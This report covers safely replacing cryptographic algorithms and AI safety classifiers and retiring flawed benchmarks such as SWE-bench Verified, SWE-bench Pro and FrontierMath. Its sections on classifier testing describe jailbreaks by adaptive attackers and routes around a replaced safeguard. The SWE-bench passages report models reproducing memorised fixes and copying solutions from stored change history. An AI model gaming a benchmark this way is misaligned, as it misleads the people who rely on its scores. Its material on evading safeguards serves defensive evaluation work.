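A program is easier to change if it calls a separate library to encrypt files instead of containing the algorithm itself. An administrator's policy then decides which algorithms the library may use. Barker and colleagues give the example of a policy that blocks encryption with Triple DES but still allows old files to be decrypted with it. The administrator can then apply NIST's "legacy use" status by changing one setting, without editing the programs that call the library.

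Two computers also need to signal to each other which algorithm they are using. If their protocol labels each algorithm, its designers can add an algorithm by assigning it a new label. Without labels, they need a new version of the whole protocol, which is much more work for a standards body.

Designers should leave room for larger keys and signatures too. An RSA signature with a 3,072-bit key is 384 bytes, while an ML-DSA signature of roughly the same strength against ordinary computers is 2,420 bytes. A program that reserves 512 bytes for a signature would need rewriting before it could use ML-DSA.

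Some equipment can't switch to a new algorithm because the old one is built into a chip or into software that no one understands anymore. Barker and colleagues suggest placing a gateway in front of such a system to encrypt its traffic with a modern algorithm. The old algorithm keeps running inside, but an eavesdropper on the outer network sees only the modern encryption.

Keeping extra algorithms available makes a system easier to change but also easier to attack, because each one adds code that may contain errors and gives an attacker another option to force on the two computers. Barker and colleagues therefore recommend removing algorithms once they are disallowed, and regularly removing options nobody uses.

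Classifiers that use little compute can be harder to move to a new model than those that use more. A classifier that runs as a separate program can usually guard a new model without being rebuilt. The probe in Anthropic's final system uses little compute, but it depends on the internal calculations of the model it guards, so an owner who replaces that model probably has to train a new probe.

### Running old and new side by side

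Users seldom all move on the same day, so the old and new components usually both have to work for a while, and owners need to know which users are ready. S/MIME, a standard for signing and encrypting email, lets each mail program list the algorithms it accepts. A sender can start using a new algorithm when every recipient's program lists it. The standard added AES in 2004 and made it compulsory in 2010, so developers had six years to add support.

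Owners of certificate systems can run two separate sets of certificates, one with the old signature method and one with the new. Checking both takes extra work, but Barker and colleagues point out that finishing the move is simple because the owner only has to stop issuing certificates in the old set and can leave the new set as it is.

The order of the steps matters if the owner may have to return to the old safeguard. Suppose a company has 200 servers that share encrypted files, and it wants to move them to a new encryption algorithm. It should first update all 200 so they can decrypt with the new algorithm, and only then let them encrypt with it. If something goes wrong, it can return to encrypting with the old algorithm, and every file stays readable. If it instead starts by updating 100 servers to encrypt with the new algorithm, the other 100 can't open the new files. If that update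 causes problems and the company reinstalls the old software everywhere, no server can open them.

A new classifier can run in the background, scoring live requests without blocking any. Suppose that, out of a million exchanges, the old classifier flags 700, the new one flags 500, and both flag 300. A small team can read all 600 exchanges on which they disagree. The 400 that only the old classifier flags show what the new one would start to allow, and the 200 that only the new one flags include its new false positives. A background run reveals little about robustness, though, because attackers have no reason to adapt to a classifier that never stops them.

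### Three tests for a new classifier

The owner should test a new classifier against known attacks, ordinary traffic and new attackers, and report the three results separately. A classifier could pass both attack tests by blocking everything, or the ordinary traffic test by blocking nothing, so the same version must pass all three at the same threshold.

**Known attacks** show whether the new classifier has lost any of the old one's protection. Cunningham and colleagues used about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to get information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They left out anyone whose attacks were in the training data, which makes the test fairer. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded against their best probe. They also combined the probe with a separate classifier and chose the weights that gave the best result on these same exchanges, so the combination's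 result may be slightly too good. Equal weights worked nearly as well, which suggests the effect was small.

**Ordinary traffic** shows how often the classifier interferes with honest users' requests. The owner should test requests from the most affected fields separately, because an average such as the 0.05% for Anthropic's final system can hide a much higher rate in one field. For example, Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the other classifiers did.

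**Fresh attackers** adapt their attacks to the new design, which happens in none of the other tests. The owner should tell them how the design works, because attackers broke several published defences more often after adapting to them. The owner should also hire people with different skills, because outside experts found universal jailbreaks for Anthropic's two-stage system that bounty participants had missed.

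### The rule of three

Testers sometimes report that a classifier missed nothing, and the strength of that result depends on how many cases they tried. If the true miss rate is p, the chance that n independent, randomly chosen harmful requests include no misses is (1 − p)^n. At 95% confidence, the highest miss rate compatible with a perfect result is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

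If a classifier misses none of 3,000 random test cases, its miss rate for such cases is probably below 0.1%. This 95% confidence limit is about 3 divided by the number of cases, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small. Showing that the rate is below 0.01% would take 30,000 cases without a miss. One miss in 3,000 raises the limit from 0.1% to about 0.16%.

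The rule applies only to requests like those in the test, and only if the cases are independent. Testers might produce their 3,000 cases by writing 100 variations on each of 30 jailbreaks. If the classifier catches either all or none of the variations on each jailbreak, the testers have effectively tested only 30 cases, and the limit is about 10%.

The rule also doesn't limit what an attacker can achieve. A miss rate of 0.1% means that one in 1,000 randomly chosen harmful requests gets through, but an attacker doesn't choose at random. Someone who finds out what the missed requests have in common can write as many more as they like. The rule suits the tests with known attacks and ordinary traffic, where an owner can draw a random sample. The owner should not use it to calculate a miss rate from the number of failed attempts by hired attackers.

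### Fable 5's biology classifier

Anthropic's replacement of one classifier in Fable 5 shows how much an outsider can learn from a published test result. When Anthropic released the model in June 2026, it blocked Fable 5 from answering almost all biology questions and sent them to an older model. It believed that Fable 5 could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, and it did not yet have a classifier that could reliably separate such requests from harmless ones. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), waiting for a better classifier would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months.

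Anthropic then spent several weeks on a replacement. It rewrote the classifier's constitution, the rules for what to block and allow, and described harmless uses in detail. It asked experts inside and outside the company for comments and retrained the classifier on new data produced from the revised rules. It then checked that the new version still "generally" caught harmful requests and research requests that could serve good or bad purposes.

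The new classifier went live on 7 August. In Anthropic's own tests, it cut biology-related requests sent to the older model by about 85%. Users could now get help with lab results, symptoms and schoolwork, and doctors could get more help with clinical tasks. The classifier still blocked virology, toxicology and molecular design, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional biology research. Anthropic offers verified life scientists more permissive safeguards on some of its other models.

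The 85% reduction in fallbacks measures convenience rather than safety. Suppose the first classifier had sent 1,000 biology requests a day to the older model, 20 of them harmful. The new one would send 150. Those 150 might include all 20 harmful requests or only 5, and the reduction would be 85% either way. Anthropic says the classifier got better at telling harmless requests from dangerous ones, and the weeks of work on its rules make that plausible. But loosening the old classifier's threshold could also produce the same reduction, and that would let more harmful requests through.

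To distinguish between these explanations, outsiders would need to know what share of harmful requests each version caught and how the new one fared against fresh attackers. Anthropic's announcement gives neither, and it omits the number of requests in its tests. Anthropic may have good results that it prefers not to publish, and a detailed list of misses by topic would help attackers. But a single overall miss rate, or the number of hours attackers spent on the new version, would help them very little. Robustness matters particularly here because the wide safety margin at launch had provided some protection against jailbreaks, and the update narrowed that margin.

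It was still sensible to start with a broad classifier and replace it with a narrower one later, because an unnecessary fallback does much less harm than a dangerous answer. If the new classifier had failed, Anthropic could also have restored the first one, which would have inconvenienced users without reducing their protection.

Changing what a classifier is supposed to block can make later figures harder to compare with earlier ones. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic reported 60% fewer false positives from its cybersecurity safeguards. Part of the reduction came from letting the model look for software vulnerabilities, though not write code to exploit them. Requests to find vulnerabilities no longer trigger false positives because Anthropic now allows them, so this part of the reduction doesn't show that the classifier became more accurate. An owner who changes both the rules and the classifier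 should also test the old classifier's decisions against the new rules, so that users can see how much each change contributed.

### Switching in stages

An owner can limit the damage from an unexpected fault by giving the new component to a few users first, but the group has to be large enough to show the fault. Suppose a service gets 100,000 requests a day and its owner expects a new classifier to flag 0.05% of them. If the owner sends 1% of the traffic to the new classifier for a day, the expected number of flags is only 0.5, so the owner wouldn't notice if the true rate were twice as high. Sending 10% of the traffic for a week should produce about 35 flags, and 70 would be a clear warning.

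A staged rollout that suits ordinary software can be risky when replacing a broken safeguard, because an attacker looks for accounts that still have the old one. Suppose the owner switches 90% of accounts, chosen at random, to a new classifier, and an attacker has 20 accounts. The chance that at least one of them still has the old classifier is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%, so the partial migration does little to stop this attacker.

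One solution is to run both classifiers for everyone during the switch and block any request that either one flags. Their combined false-positive rate is at most the sum of the two rates, so classifiers that wrongly flag 0.07% and 0.05% of requests would together wrongly flag at most 0.12%. The owner also pays to run both. That may be reasonable for a few weeks to avoid relying on the broken classifier alone for some users.

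The owner needs a fallback in case the new component fails. Reinstalling the old component also restores its known weakness, so it is safer to turn off the risky feature at the same time. For an AI model, the owner could also send all requests on the affected subject to a weaker model until the repair is ready. Before installing the new component, the owner should decide which measurements would trigger the fallback and who can order it at night or on a weekend.

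### POODLE and the old version left switched on

Attackers may be able to bring back an old option that nobody uses any more. SSL 3.0, an early protocol for protecting web traffic, got a successor in 1999, but many browsers and servers still supported it in 2014 to stay compatible with old equipment. Möller, Duong and Kotowicz (2014) showed in *This POODLE Bites* that this support put users with modern software at risk.

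Browsers and servers normally agreed on the newest version that both supported, and the protocol protected this agreement from tampering. But some faulty servers dropped the connection when a browser offered a version they didn't recognise. Browser makers worked around this by having the browser retry with older and older versions. An attacker who controlled the network could interrupt the first attempts so that the browser fell back to SSL 3.0, even though the server supported a newer version.

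Once the connection used SSL 3.0, the attacker could recover a login cookie by getting the victim's browser to send repeated requests, for example from a malicious web page. This took an average of 256 requests per byte, or about 4,100 requests for 16 bytes. The downgrade attack worked because the retries bypassed the protection that the designers had built into the normal agreement.

Möller and colleagues found no way to repair SSL 3.0, but switching it off in either the browser or the server stopped the attack completely. For owners who still needed it, they recommended a signal that marks a connection attempt as a retry, so that a server that supports a newer version can refuse it. The signal works only if both the browser and the server have the update, so it reduced the danger while owners removed SSL 3.0 but was not a substitute for removing it.

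If an AI service sends requests to its old classifier whenever the new one takes too long to respond, an attacker who can cause delays can still exploit the old classifier's weaknesses. When the new classifier takes too long, the service should refuse the request or send it to a less capable model.

### How slowly owners replaced weak Debian keys

A software update doesn't fix weak keys that people have already generated. In September 2006, a developer working on Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, changed its copy of the OpenSSL cryptography library to stop a warning. The change also removed nearly all the randomness from the keys it generated. Each common key length had only 294,912 possible keys, and an attacker could compute them all in hours or days. Debian announced the flaw and released a fix in May 2008.

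The repaired library generated good keys, but the weak ones remained in use until their owners replaced them. A website owner had to create a new key, obtain a new certificate and install it. Some certificate authorities, the companies that issue certificates, offered free replacements. *CAs Not Getting Big Response to Debian Encryption Flaw* (Prince, 2008) reports that ten days after the announcement, these companies said few businesses had accepted the offer.

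Yilek, Rescorla and colleagues (2009), in *When Private Keys are Public*, measured how quickly server owners replaced the weak Debian keys. Starting four days after the announcement, they connected to more than 50,000 web servers about once a day for almost six months. They found 751 servers with weak keys. By the end, 507 of these had good keys, 206 still had weak ones and 38 had stopped responding. In earlier studies of serious software flaws, owners did most of their patching within weeks and then almost stopped, but owners replaced the Debian keys slowly and steadily throughout the study.

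Some of this progress came from routine certificate expiry. Certificates expire after a year or two, and 34% of all servers in the survey, including those that had never had a weak key, changed theirs during the six months. Some owners may therefore have replaced weak keys without ever hearing of the flaw.

68% of individual servers had moved to good keys, but the figure falls to 51% (241 of 473) if each group of servers that shared a certificate counts as one case. Some organisations used one certificate on many servers and replaced it on all of them at once. An owner who reports progress by the number of machines may overlook many small users who have done nothing.

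Some replacements didn't help. Yilek and colleagues recorded 34 cases in which a server exchanged one weak certificate for another. In 24 of them, a certificate authority had issued a new certificate for the same weak key. Another 22 servers switched from good certificates to compromised ones. Restoring a backup or setting up a new machine with an old key would have this effect, but the survey could not establish the cause.

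The certificate authorities were in the best position to stop this, because they issued every new web certificate and could compare each key with a list of weak ones. Many checked, but not consistently. In May 2022, fourteen years after the announcement, the CA/Browser Forum (2022), where certificate authorities and browser makers agree on common standards, was still drafting a rule to spell out that authorities must check for weak Debian keys of every length they accept.

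Email had no such checkpoint. Mail servers can sign outgoing messages with a system called DKIM, which publishes the key for checking the signature in the sender's internet records. DKIM keys never expire, and no authority approves them. In *16 years of CVE-2008-0166*, Böck (2024) collected 355,055 of these records and found weak Debian keys in 855 (0.24%). Anyone could have forged signed email from these domains, which included those of several large technology companies.

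Of the 855 organisations, 777 had records containing the same key, and most of those records pointed to a single email company. That company fixed most of the problem at once by replacing its key. An owner who measures residual use should therefore group the results by who can fix them, since a few suppliers may account for most of what is left.

### Late exceptions for SHA-1 certificates

Browser makers removed SHA-1 differently, by agreeing with certificate authorities that none would issue new SHA-1 certificates for public websites after 2015. In early 2016 the payment processor Worldpay asked for an exception because about 10,000 of its card terminals could not use certificates with a newer hash function. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, agreed in February that the certificate authority Symantec could issue nine SHA-1 certificates. Other payment companies asked for exceptions later that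 year.

Refusing the exceptions would have stopped shops from taking card payments, but granting them put other people at risk. Every new SHA-1 signature gave an attacker another chance to use a collision prepared in advance. Because the payment terminals relied on the same certificate authorities as web browsers, a forged certificate could have deceived browser users anywhere. Later applicants had to publish the exact contents of each certificate beforehand so that cryptographers could look for signs of a prepared collision.

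Payment companies could have avoided much of this by giving their terminals a separate certificate authority that browsers didn't trust. Their old equipment would then have put only their own system at risk. Such a separation is much harder to make two months after the deadline. An owner can look for these cases earlier, while making its inventory, by asking which devices can't change and who else depends on the same keys.

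Chrome and Firefox stopped accepting SHA-1 certificates from public authorities in early 2017, and Microsoft's browsers followed in May. Chrome allowed companies to keep using SHA-1 for certificates from their own internal authorities, but only if an administrator turned on a setting, which stopped working in 2019. This exception was better than the earlier ones because it affected only the organisations that chose it and its end date was known in advance.

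### Evidence that the migration is complete

An owner can say that it has finished when it has evidence of four kinds.

| Evidence | For a cryptographic algorithm | For a safety classifier |
|---|---|---|
| The system refuses the old option | A test program that offers only the old algorithm fails to connect | No route to the model, including resellers and internal tools, still uses the old classifier |
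| The owner has measured what remains | Regular scans count old keys and certificates, grouped by who can replace them | Logs show which classifier version handled each request |
| Every exception has an owner and an end date | A named person answers for each old device, and its permission lapses on a set day | A named person answers for each customer with different safeguards |
| The way back is safe | Reinstalling the previous release leaves the old algorithm switched off | A failure or a delay leads to a refusal or a weaker model |

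To check the first item, the owner has to try the old option. Logs that show no use of it are not enough, because the next person to use it may be an attacker. When Böck reported a weak key to Seznam, a Czech email provider, its security team replied that the company wasn't actively using that key. But the key was still in Seznam's public records, so other mail servers would have accepted a forged signature made with it.

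The owner should repeat the measurements because systems can revert after switching, as the 22 servers that went back to compromised certificates did. A scan a month after the switch will find users who never moved, and another after a year may find old components that came back with a restored backup or a new supplier. The owner should also publish how much of the system each scan covered. If a scan covers 80% of an organisation's servers and finds no old keys, the other 20% may still have some.

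The list of exceptions should include interim measures, such as Anthropic's 30-day retention of all Fable 5 traffic, because they otherwise have no set end. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic let eligible customers return to zero data retention until it can offer a new monitoring system that keeps the records in storage the customer controls.

The rollback procedure is the easiest item to overlook because nobody uses it while the new component works. The owner can test it on a spare copy of the system by making the new component fail on purpose, restoring the last backup and then trying the attack that led to the retirement. If the attack works, the owner has to change the backup or the rollback procedure before closing the migration.

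## Retiring an evaluation and interpreting its old scores

After an evaluation is retired, its scores remain in papers, on leaderboards and in safety reports, and people keep citing them. The evaluation's owner therefore has to explain what people can still conclude from the old scores. Anyone who relied on those scores for a decision has to work out whether the decision is still justified.

### Seven reasons to retire a benchmark

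In *Deprecating Benchmarks*, San Joaquin and colleagues list seven reasons to stop using a benchmark. If a fault affects only some questions, the owner can correct or remove those and keep the rest, which the paper calls partial deprecation. The paper usually recommends full deprecation if the test no longer measures anything people need to know.

| Reason | Example | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|
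| Saturation | The best models all score near the maximum | None given |
| Contamination | Models have memorised some of the questions | Partial: remove leaked questions or vary their details |
| Statistical bias | A model earns a high score by always giving the commonest answer | Partial: rebalance the questions |
| Labelling errors | A check of MMLU put the share of faulty questions at 6.49% | Partial if the errors are few and correctable, otherwise full |
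| Obsolete tasks | A test gives unscrambling words as much weight as reasoning about causes | Full |
| Invalid assumptions | A test hides one fact in a long text, but real users need several facts combined | Full |
| Changed meanings | People now use a word differently than they did when the labellers classified it | None given |

San Joaquin and colleagues set no numerical thresholds for these criteria. They compare them to case law, in which precedents gradually settle what counts as bad enough. This leaves room for judgement, but it also lets an owner argue indefinitely that its benchmark is not bad enough yet.

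A benchmark's owner can set its own limit on flawed questions by comparing their share with the score differences people use the benchmark to measure. If two models differ by 3 points and 16% of the questions are flawed, the flaws could account for the whole difference. The same benchmark might still distinguish a model that scores 20 from one that scores 70.

### Assessment, reporting and notification

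San Joaquin and colleagues divide a benchmark's retirement into three phases. In the assessment phase, the owner checks whether scores are levelling off near the maximum, reads published criticism, asks users about problems, and decides between partial and full deprecation. San Joaquin and colleagues recommend that owners repeat this assessment regularly and plan for retirement when they create the benchmark.

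In the reporting phase, the owner publishes a deprecation report that gives the reason for retiring the benchmark, the evidence, a timetable and any replacement. The report should also explain how to interpret past results and how to get permission to use the old benchmark for research or a legal investigation.

The owner of a benchmark should announce a decision to withdraw or correct it wherever the benchmark first appeared, and should note the change in catalogues, much as journals mark retracted papers. The owner should also write directly to users whose evaluations may now be invalid. A corrected benchmark needs a new version number, which people should report with every score.

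San Joaquin and colleagues wrote two partly fictional reports as examples, both about SWE-bench, a real test of programming ability. In one, an unnamed public body announces in May 2025 that it will deprecate parts of the original version in November. The report describes real faults in the test. Reviewers had thrown out 68.3% of the problems they examined because of vague descriptions, unfair tests or other defects. The body tells users that old results are no longer valid for comparison and recommends a cleaned-up version called SWE-bench Verified. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on that version too.

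### When the creators will not act

A benchmark's creators may disagree that it is broken, or may have moved on to other work. San Joaquin and colleagues propose letting government agencies, industry bodies and public-interest groups deprecate it themselves and publish lists of deprecated benchmarks. In their hypothetical example, a university group builds a test of whether models can help synthesise controlled chemicals, then runs out of money to maintain it. A safety institute asks the group to retire the test, waits for a set period and, when nobody replies, writes the deprecation report itself.

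In another of their scenarios, the institute considers the matter urgent and lists the test before telling the group. The group appeals, the institute says what needs to change, and the group produces a corrected version. The institute then directs users to that version. Listing first seems reasonable for a test of dangerous abilities, because the institute can remove a mistaken listing but may not be able to undo a release that relied on a bad score.

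An appeals process should at least name a contact, set a date for an answer and let the creators propose partial rather than full deprecation. San Joaquin and colleagues also want a board of independent experts to review decisions. For the European Union, they suggest that the AI Office, which oversees the bloc's rules on general-purpose AI, maintain the list for safety-critical tests. Companies selling models in the EU, which could otherwise ignore the list, would then have to update their published test results within a period set by the Office.

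### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench measures whether an AI model can fix faults in real software. Its problems come from 12 public projects written in Python, and each involves a fault that someone reported and a programmer fixed. The model receives the report and the code from before the fix, then writes its own change. It passes if the changed code passes a set of tests that the model has not seen, including those the programmer wrote for the original fix.

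In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of these problems, with three engineers on each, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Brand and Denain (2025), of the research organisation Epoch AI, examined this set in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* They found 85 problems that none of the five best leaderboard entries had solved, checked 40 of them by hand, and judged 14 invalid. From this they estimated that between 5% and 10% of the whole set was flawed. They also rated the risk of contamination as high, because the projects and their fixes were public.

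OpenAI's own audit, published in February 2026, was less favourable. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), it covered the 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138, or 82 problems:

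- In 49, the tests demanded a particular way of writing the fix. One test looked for a function by name, although the problem description never mentioned that name, so many correct solutions failed.
- In 26, the tests checked for things that the description had not asked for. One original fix had dealt with three separate faults, and the model was told about only one.
- The other 7 had miscellaneous faults.

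These 82 problems make up 16.4% of the full set, which is a minimum because OpenAI did not audit the other 362. Even this minimum is well above Epoch's estimate, though Brand and Denain had tried to be strict. The two teams chose their problems differently, and they probably also disagreed about how much a programmer should be able to infer from a vague description. Auditors should publish their marking rules so that others can tell whether results differ because of the problems chosen or the standards applied.

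The audit also found evidence that models had seen the answers. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns about each problem. Each reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. Gemini did so once when given only the problem's identification number. GPT-5 had access to the answers and might have revealed them, so OpenAI used another model to check the worst cases for leaks and reviewed its published examples by hand. It did not report what share of the 500 problems each model had memorised.

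The two faults made each other worse. If a test demands a detail that the description omits, a model that has seen the original fix can supply that detail, while a model that programs better but hasn't seen the fix will fail. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in its written reasoning for one of them, it recalled the release notes that mentioned the missing detail. Those 31 problems are worth 6.2 points on the 500-problem test, and the best published score had risen by 6 points in the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. Memory could therefore produce a rise of that size, though this doesn't prove that it did.

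If all 82 flawed problems were impossible without prior knowledge, a model without that knowledge could score at most 83.6%. Models were already close to that limit, and OpenAI concluded that further gains would mostly reflect exposure to the test. It stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended that other developers do the same.

In June 2026, the SWE-bench website still described Verified as a set for "reliable evaluation". A notice there would have reached users who don't follow OpenAI's announcements.

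### The retraction of SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended that developers use SWE-bench Pro until better tests were available. Pro is a harder benchmark from the company Scale AI, with 731 public tasks in several programming languages. OpenAI had checked it for contamination and found some, though much less than in Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete fix word for word. In its announcement, OpenAI did not mention checking whether Pro's tests were fair.

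The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit research organisation, also switched its public dashboard to SWE-Bench Pro. Its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains that CAIS made the change because models were approaching the maximum score on earlier tests and it expected Pro to give a clearer signal.

In July 2026 OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit in which an automated filter flagged 286 suspect tasks. Researchers working with AI agents judged 200 of them broken, or 27.4% of the full set. Five software engineers also reviewed each suspect task and found 249 broken, or 34.1% of the full set. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the full set was broken. Nobody reviewed the other 445 tasks as closely, so some of them may be broken too.

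Many of the faults, such as tests that demanded unstated details, had also appeared in Verified. Other tests were so weak that an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers considered weak tests the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, or about 69.

The best model had passed 80.3% of the tasks on Pro, leaving about 144 unsolved. If the engineers were right about all 249 tasks, about 180 were broken in ways that should make them harder to pass, so the best model must have passed at least 36 of those. It may have guessed the missing details or remembered the original fixes, or the engineers may have been too strict. OpenAI did not publish enough detail to tell which.

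### What to check before naming a successor

OpenAI knew in February that unfair tests were common in Verified, and Pro's tasks came from the same kind of source. A fairly small check would have found the problem. If 30% of tasks are broken, a random sample of 30 should contain about 9 broken ones, and the chance of finding fewer than 3 is about 0.2%. With five engineers reviewing each task, checking the sample would take 150 reviews, compared with 1,430 for the 286 tasks in the July audit.

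The sample should include tasks that models pass as well as tasks they fail. OpenAI's first audit looked only at problems that o3 often failed, so it was unlikely to find tests that were too easy to satisfy. An outside check suggests that Verified had such tests too. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, paid four maintainers from three of the 12 projects to review changes that the automatic grader had accepted. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that they would have rejected many of them. Maintainers may reject working code for reasons such as style, so some of these changes probably did fix the bug.

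The owner should also look for shortcuts. Before OpenAI's retraction, the testing company Artificial Analysis had dropped Pro from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' stored change history, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Testers can prevent such copying by deleting every change made after the original fault report and cutting off network access, as Epoch AI does when it runs Verified (*SWE-bench Verified*).

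A successor also needs room for scores to rise. The best pass rate on Pro went from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, so even a flawless version would soon have needed replacing. If no candidate passes all these checks, the owner can still retire the old test and say that it has no replacement. OpenAI was in that position in July, when it called for new benchmarks written by experienced programmers but named no replacement.

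OpenAI carried out both audits itself. It had helped to create Verified, it sells models that compete on both benchmarks, and it used its own models to find suspect tasks and to test competitors for contamination. Its findings are still fairly credible because they count against its own earlier work and advice, but nobody outside the company appears to have repeated either audit. An independent team could do so by reviewing a random sample of tasks without first seeing OpenAI's verdicts.

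### Correcting FrontierMath instead of retiring it

Epoch kept its mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath, even though it had a higher share of faulty problems than either version of SWE-bench. The original set had 350 problems, most of which Epoch has never published. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* warned in a notice dated 11 May 2026 that an AI-assisted review had found apparently fatal errors in about a third of them, and promised corrected scores after people had checked the findings.

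Epoch released version 2 a month later. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that the new version corrected 135 problems and removed 12, or 42% of the original set in total. Epoch still links to version 1, so outsiders can compare the published results, but they can't check most of the corrections because the problems are private. Epoch also discloses that OpenAI paid for the benchmark's development and has exclusive access to some of the problems.

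The different outcomes suggest that the number of errors matters less than whether the owner can repair them. Once a mathematician corrects a wrong answer, the problem is as useful as before. But correcting SWE-bench Verified's tests would not have removed the original fixes from models that had already learned them.

The errors had made models look weaker than they were. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that models ranked in a similar order on the corrected version but all scored higher. On the day of its release, Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on Tier 4, the hardest part, leaving about five of the 41 unpublished problems unsolved. The corrected benchmark was therefore close to saturation.

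### Rescoring old results

After removing flawed questions, an owner can sometimes correct an old score without running the model again. Suppose two models each scored 60 on a test of 100 questions, and an audit finds that 20 are flawed. Model A solved 2 of the flawed questions, so it solved 58 of the 80 sound ones, or 72.5%. Model B solved 12 of the flawed questions, so it solved 48 of the sound ones, or 60%. Model B's success on questions that should have been nearly impossible is also a reason to suspect contamination.

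Total scores alone are not enough to correct an evaluation's old results for faulty questions. The owner also has to keep each model's result on every question, and preferably its full answers. If the answer key was wrong but the question was clear, the owner can regrade the stored answers. If the question itself has changed, the owner has to run the model on it again.

### Connecting old and new scales

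When most of an evaluation's questions change, its owner can link the old and new scores by running the same systems on both versions. METR did this in January 2026 for its time horizon, a measure of AI ability. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task duration, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which METR predicts a model will succeed half the time.

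METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a change from 170 tasks to 228. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, in many cases because the description was confusing, the scoring was wrong or models could cheat. It also more than doubled the number of tasks that take a person at least eight hours, from 14 to 31. These are some of the results for models that it measured on both sets, in minutes, with confidence intervals in brackets:

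| Model | Change | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 0314 | −35% | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
| GPT-4 1106 | −57% | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | +7% | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| Claude Opus 4 | +18% | 86 (44–144) | 101 (58–170) |
| o3 | +29% | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | +55% | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +11% | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

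One model's change in score cannot be used to convert other models' old scores, because the new tasks made weaker models look worse and stronger ones look better, by amounts that differed from model to model. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon went from 289 minutes to 320, a factor of about 1.11. Applying that factor to GPT-5's old score gives 153 minutes, but METR measured 214 on the new tasks. For GPT-4 1106 it gives 9.4 minutes, but METR measured 3.6. The seven models in the table kept the same order, so old rankings are safer to reuse than old ratios. Opus 4.5's horizon was about 2.1 times GPT-5's on the old tasks and about 1.5 times on the new ones.

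The rise of 31 minutes is also small compared with the uncertainty. The upper limit of the interval for Opus 4.5 was more than 21 hours on the old tasks and about 12 hours on the new ones, so the main improvement was in precision. These intervals show how much the estimate might vary with an entirely different set of tasks. Since the old and new sets share many tasks, the intervals overstate the uncertainty about the change in the estimate.

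METR had changed its testing software at the same time, so it ran the old tasks on the new software to separate the two effects. Opus 4.5 scored 270 minutes in that test, which suggests that the new software lowered its time horizon by 19 minutes and the new tasks raised it by 50, although random variation makes this split very rough. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon on the old tasks rose from 122 minutes with the old software to 164 with the new.

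Changes in software can matter more than this. DeepSeek R1-0528 scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified with Epoch's tools, while its developer reported 57.6% with different tools, according to Brand and Denain. Scores rose significantly when Epoch upgraded its tools in February 2026. Epoch AI explains that it retested the most important models and that its main graph now leaves out results from before the upgrade.

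METR measured only 14 of its 33 earlier models on the new tasks. The rest were too weak to affect the trend, needed different software, or were no longer available to the public. An owner who expects to replace an evaluation should therefore run the new version on old models while they are still available. METR did this for two models shortly before their developer withdrew them.

METR kept the old scores for the oldest models, and in the combined trend the time horizon still doubled about every 196 days. But the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days on the old tasks to 89 days on the new ones. This raised the estimated growth from about 10-fold to about 17-fold a year, mostly for the same models. METR attributes the difference to a slightly different mix of difficulty in the new tasks.

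Readers can easily mistake such a change for faster progress. A LessWrong post, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, cited the new release and reported growth of about 10 times a year, up from about 3 times before 2024. It treated this as a sign that human-level AI might be only a few years away. The old tasks already showed a speed-up after 2024, but the size of the speed-up depends on the new tasks.

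Two months later METR also corrected its calculations. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that fixing a statistical mistake had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. If Opus 4.5's fell by the full amount, 320 minutes would become 256. The old figure of 289 may have contained the same mistake, so comparing it with 256 would not show that the new tasks lowered the model's score. A published score needs to be labelled with the versions of both the tasks and the calculation. METR's website labels the old and new series separately, which makes such faulty comparisons less likely.

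### Decisions that relied on a retired test

Suppose a company decided that a model scoring below 60% on a 100-problem coding test was too weak to need extra safeguards. Its model scored 55%, so the company released it without them. An audit later found that 16 of the problems were impossible. If the model solved none of those, it solved 55 of the 84 sound problems, or 65%, which is above the limit. The company followed its own rule, but the score it used was too low.

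The direction of the error determines which decisions an owner should look at first.

| Fault | Effect on the score | Decision most at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Tests reject correct answers | The model looks less capable than it is | Releasing it with few safeguards |
| The model saw the answers in training | The model looks more capable than it is | Trusting it with work it cannot do |
| A safeguard faced only a fixed set of old attacks | The safeguard looks stronger than it is | Releasing a dangerous model behind it |
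| The best models all score near the maximum | A new model looks no more capable than the last | Reusing the last model's safeguards |

The safest response is to retest models with a sound evaluation, starting with those that people still use and that could cause serious harm. If the old score was the only evidence that a risky feature was safe, the company should restrict the feature until the new result arrives.

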